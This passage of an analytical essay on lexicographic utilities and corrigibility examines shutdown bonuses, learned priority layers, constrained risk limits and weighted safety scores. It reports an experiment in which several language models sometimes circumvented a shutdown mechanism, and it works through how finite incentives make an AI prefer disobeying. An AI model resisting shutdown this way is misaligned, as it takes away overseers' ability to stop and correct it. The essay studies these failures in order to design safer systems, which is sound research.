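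The proof in the other direction builds the list from the preferences:

1. Countable Independence rules out any endless sequence of improvements in which each is at least twice as large as the last.
2. So there is some improvement e that sets an upper limit on the size of all the others. Otherwise we could keep finding one at least twice as large.
3. Measure every improvement against e. This gives the first utility, which is bounded. Improvements smaller than every positive fraction of e count as zero.
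4. Repeat the procedure for the improvements that counted as zero. This gives the second utility, and so on, possibly for infinitely many rounds.

If the agent also satisfies Continuity, the first round measures everything and the list contains a single bounded utility. Russell shows that dropping the Archimedean axiom doesn't remove the difficulties of the St. Petersburg game, because every utility on the list still has to be bounded. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover had suggested that it would. If we rank obedience above the happy-life planner's count of lives, the planner will still have all its old problems whenever its options tie on obedience. Countable Independence rules out the St. Petersburg problem but doesn't protect against Pascal's wager.

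### A bonus for shutting down

The shutdown problem is to design an AI that shuts down when told to, does not try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise does its work well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that this is difficult. An AI that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

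In an experiment cited by Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks.

Benavoli and colleagues require that an AI's preferences about its tasks do not depend on whether it shuts down, and that its preferences about shutting down do not depend on its tasks. Its utility is then the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that the AI can always comply only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction. The AI gets a bonus for shutting down if the person says "shut down", and for staying on if the person says "stay on".

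Any finite bonus for obeying can be too small if enough tasks remain. Suppose the bonus is 15 and each task is worth up to 10. With one task left, the AI gets 15 for obeying and at most 10 for disobeying, so it shuts down. With three tasks left, it can get 30 for disobeying, so it carries on. Increasing the bonus to 31 solves the problem only until someone adds a fourth task. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but it would make the AI indifferent between all the ways of obeying, however well or badly it had worked. A two-layer objective, which ranks outcomes first by obedience and then by task performance, avoids both problems.

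| After a command to shut down | Bonus of 15 | Infinite bonus | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey, with work worth 2 | 17 | ∞ | (1, 2) |
| Obey, with work worth 10 | 25 | ∞ | (1, 10) |
| Disobey and do three tasks | 30 | 30 | (0, 30) |

The AI doesn't need two layers if the value of its tasks has a known limit. If it can receive a reward of at most 10 per step and its discount factor is 0.99, all future work is worth at most 1,000, so a bonus of 1,001 is enough to outweigh it.

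Benavoli and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus and the two-layer utility give the same ranking. This holds only if it is certain whether the AI will obey. Suppose a shortcut worth 10 lowers the chance that the AI will obey from 100% to 99.9%. With a bonus of 15, the shortcut lowers the expected bonus by only 0.015, so the AI takes it, whereas with the two-layer utility it never does.

### Can an AI learn the layers?

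Benavoli and colleagues think that layers like these are hard to learn from preference data, even from people who never make mistakes. If the data doesn't record the person's instructions, the AI learns whichever preference was more common. It will then either always prefer to shut down and try to make that happen, or always prefer to stay on and resist shutdown. If the data does record the instructions but contains too few examples, the AI may obey during some tasks and not others. They suggest building in the shutdown layer and learning only the value of the tasks, but leave how to implement a layered utility to future work. In any case, no finite set of choices could show that obedience has infinite priority and not just a very high one.

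Layers are not always impossible to learn. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, present a method called LORI that infers several rewards and their order of priority. In each layer, one option counts as better only if its lead in reward is large enough. The probability that it does is

1/(1 + e^(−α(lead − ε))),

where ε is the threshold for a significant lead and α measures how consistently people choose. If neither option is significantly better, the choice passes to the next layer.

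They first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. The top goal was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at five or above, and the second was to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, LORI learned to predict new preferences with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method that fitted a single reward. The test favoured LORI because the comparisons came from a two-layer model of the kind it assumes.

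Hüyük and colleagues then applied LORI to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019. The learned preferences ranked a patient's need for a transplant above the benefit they would get from it. When two patients' expected survival without a transplant differed by more than about 65 days, almost no difference in benefit could outweigh the difference in need. Hüyük and colleagues describe the needier patient as guaranteed the organ, but according to the learned probabilities, at a difference of 100 days the needier patient is preferred only about 60% of the time if the other patient would benefit far more.

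The learned top layer also gave some weight to benefit. Each day of need had a weight of 0.0139 and each day of benefit 0.0001, so 139 days of benefit could offset one day of need. This hardly matters for livers because nobody gains tens of thousands of days. But suppose an AI's learned obedience score gave 1 for obeying and 0.0001 for each unit of work. More than 10,000 units of work would outweigh obedience, so if the value of work had no cap, giving the obedience score priority wouldn't ensure that the AI obeyed.

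### Tasks that real-valued rewards can't express

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real-number rewards are inadequate for some tasks. For example, there could be an endless sequence of songs, each better than the last by at least some fixed amount, and a masterpiece better than all of them by at least the same amount. If that amount is 1 and the first song has a reward of 0, later songs must have rewards of at least 1, 2, 3 and so on, which eventually exceed any real number we could assign to the masterpiece.

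A robotic surgeon might face a similar problem if each of many bad procedures were significantly worse than the last, but all were significantly better than killing the patient. Alexander gives mathematical theories as another example, for readers who doubt that songs or operations have this structure. Each theory in a sequence can prove that the previous one is consistent, and another theory can prove that all of them together are consistent.

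Real numbers can still rank the songs correctly, for example with rewards of 2 for the masterpiece and 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the other songs. This loses only the fixed gap between successive songs. Alexander thinks such shrinking gaps mislead the agent. But if the gaps measure how the agent ranks gambles, they must shrink by Russell's theorem, even in a layered utility. If each song were better than the last by a fixed amount, that layer of the utility would be unbounded.

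A very large finite reward can't always replace an infinite one. Alexander gives the example of an agent with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the others. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the blue button is better at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and the agent would get more from the red button in that time. We could make the blue button's rewards grow to compensate, but only because we already know which button is better. A fixed shutdown bonus fails similarly, because the value of the alternative can grow without limit.

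Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, since a generally intelligent system could at least attempt all these tasks. That step is doubtful because the rewards used to train a system don't have to express every task it can later understand.

He suggests two remedies. The first is to give the agent preferences instead of rewards, but this doesn't help if developers then fit a real-valued reward to the preferences, as they do in RLHF. The second is to use a larger number system, such as the surreal numbers or formal Laurent series. A formal Laurent series is a list of coefficients in order of importance, so it behaves much like a layered utility. He considers these series fairly practical for simple cases, such as an infinite penalty for killing a patient. He thinks surreal numbers are more promising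 for general intelligence, but hesitates to call them practical.

### Layered goals over many steps

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent ranks gambles over sequences of events, and past events don't affect how it ranks possible futures. Its preferences then determine a list of rewards for each event, and multipliers that act as discount factors.

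They also give a condition under which the agent needs exactly two layers. Suppose there is one kind of disaster, and the agent ranks any gamble with a chance of it, however small, below every gamble with no chance of it. If the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when no disaster is possible, and the first three in general, its first utility is −1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else. Its second is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes and 0 for a disaster. The agent therefore minimises the chance of disaster and breaks ties by the expected value of the second utility.

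In this model, a disaster also cancels everything the agent gained before it. A reward of 10 now, followed by a 20% chance of disaster, counts as 8 in the second layer.

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent discounts future rewards, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds with layered rewards, so it does not depend on the Archimedean axiom.

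The proof assumes that every layer discounts the future, but the disaster layer doesn't, because its multiplier is exactly 1 until the process ends. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the paper's main example. A separate argument should work for that example, since a run that continues forever without a disaster is a success.

With other goals, an AI may have no best policy. Suppose its top goal is to shut down eventually, and it gets a small reward for each step it works before then. Like the agent with the button, it always gains by waiting one more step. Discounting the top layer would make it shut down at once. But discounting a layer about avoiding disasters would make an AI give little weight to distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would accept a 10% risk of disaster 1,000 steps from now to avoid a 0.001% risk immediately.

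### Differences of one in a trillion

Strict priority has a serious drawback when the agent is uncertain. An AI that gives avoiding disaster strict priority over curing disease would refuse to cure a disease if the cure carried a two-in-a-trillion chance of disaster and doing nothing carried a one-in-a-trillion chance. Lower-priority goals matter only when the options tie exactly on the top goal, which would almost never happen with estimated probabilities. Nobody can estimate such risks to the nearest trillionth, so small errors in the estimates would decide almost everything the AI did.

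Capping the utilities in the top layer doesn't help, because the problem comes from the layer's priority, not the size of its utilities. Pascal's mugger would only have to convince the AI that refusing him made a disaster slightly more likely, without naming an enormous number of victims.

The cancer example of Hüyük and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. Their top goal gives no credit for raising the average white blood cell count above five, which is meant to leave room for treating the tumour. But the simulated counts vary randomly, so there is always some chance that the average will fall below five, and each treatment increases that chance. If we took the priority literally, the best plan would be to withhold treatment. The researchers trained their policies with an algorithm that allows thresholds, which makes the goal usable.

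Benavoli and colleagues raise the same objection. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to get a coffee. They reply that "shut down when told" is a much clearer instruction. The AI either complies or it doesn't, so options often tie on this goal, and lower-priority goals can decide between them. Other people can make the shutdown safe in advance, as a qualified pilot does by being ready to take over from an autopilot.

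This reply works if the AI knows what the instruction is and is certain it can comply. It gives up much of what a designer might want from the top layer, because a layer that covers only the current command gives the AI no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If the layer also covered the chance of obeying future commands, the AI could spend all its time inspecting the button, since each inspection might make a failure slightly less likely. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that people make mistakes about tasks but never about shutdown. They think strict priority for vaguer rules is much harder to achieve, but possible with enough safeguards around the AI.

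### Thresholds and slack

A designer can tell the AI to keep the risk within a limit and then do as much good as it can. This is a constrained decision process, and it violates Independence as well as Continuity. Suppose the limit is 1%, a plan with no risk is worth 1, and a plan with a 2% risk is worth 10. The AI isn't allowed to choose the risky plan, but it can flip a fair coin between the two plans, because the overall risk is then 1%. The coin flip has an expected value of 5.5, so it is the AI's best option, even though it may lead to the plan the AI isn't allowed to choose directly.

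Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained process may need to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The AI also has no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the limit. If the limit applies to each decision separately, small risks can accumulate. Over 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

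Slack between layers is a more flexible remedy. The AI ignores differences in the top layer that are smaller than some threshold, as people do in LORI's model. But this can make its preferences circular. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with two layers, in which only differences greater than 1 count:

| Option | Top layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | −2 |

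A and B differ by only 0.6 in the top layer, so the second layer determines their ranking, and A is better than B. For the same reason, B is better than C. But C scores 1.2 higher than A in the top layer, so C is better than A.

An AI with these preferences could also lose a lot of safety in small steps. If it can repeatedly give up 0.6 in the top layer to gain 2 in the second, each exchange looks like an improvement, but ten of them lower the top layer by 6. A designer who wants Transitivity therefore can't use this kind of slack.

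We could instead measure slack from the best available option. The AI would discard every option more than 1 below the highest top-layer score and choose the best of the rest by the second layer. Given all three options above, it would choose B, because A is too far below C. If C, the safest option, were not available, it would choose A, which is less safe than B. The AI's choice between A and B would then depend on an option that it doesn't take.

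### Large finite weights

The remaining option is to give up infinite priority and use very large weights. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The AI's overall utility is a weighted sum of these scores, with each weight larger than the next, so it is not strictly lexicographic, although Nayebi calls it that. This works only because the task score is capped. If it were unbounded, a large enough task score would outweigh the other four, whatever finite weights they had.

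A weighted sum satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it solves the one-in-a-trillion problem because tiny differences in safety change the sum only slightly. However, the AI will trade a small enough amount of safety for task performance. In Nayebi's design, the weight on irreversible effects must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where c is the size of the smallest effect that the AI must never trade away. If B is 10 and c is 0.01, the weight on irreversible effects must be more than 2,000 times as large. Halving c doubles this ratio, so no finite weight can protect against effects of every size.

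The scores can also be wrong, since the AI may have to learn them. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of violating a safety requirement is at most

(planning error + 4 × error in the total score) × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃),

where the three margins m measure how far the weights exceed the minimum required. If each margin is 100 and the first bracket is 1, the chance is at most 3%.

Larger weights don't necessarily improve this guarantee, because they also magnify errors. Suppose the score for deferring has a weight of 1,000 and is wrong by 0.01. This adds 10 to the error in the total score and 40 to the first bracket. If the other two margins are still 100, the bound is above 80%, which guarantees very little. The AI might behave much better than this, but we couldn't conclude that from the theorem.

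Nayebi also extends the result to many steps, but under very restrictive conditions. If g is the discount factor, each margin must be larger than 2g/(1 − g) times the sum of the weights, where the task weight is first multiplied by B. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the weight on those effects, and the sum is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8g/(1 − g) is less than 1, so g must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1/81 of the same reward now, so the theorem does not cover an AI that plans far ahead. Nayebi leaves automatic adjustment of the weights, especially for discount factors close to 1, to future work.
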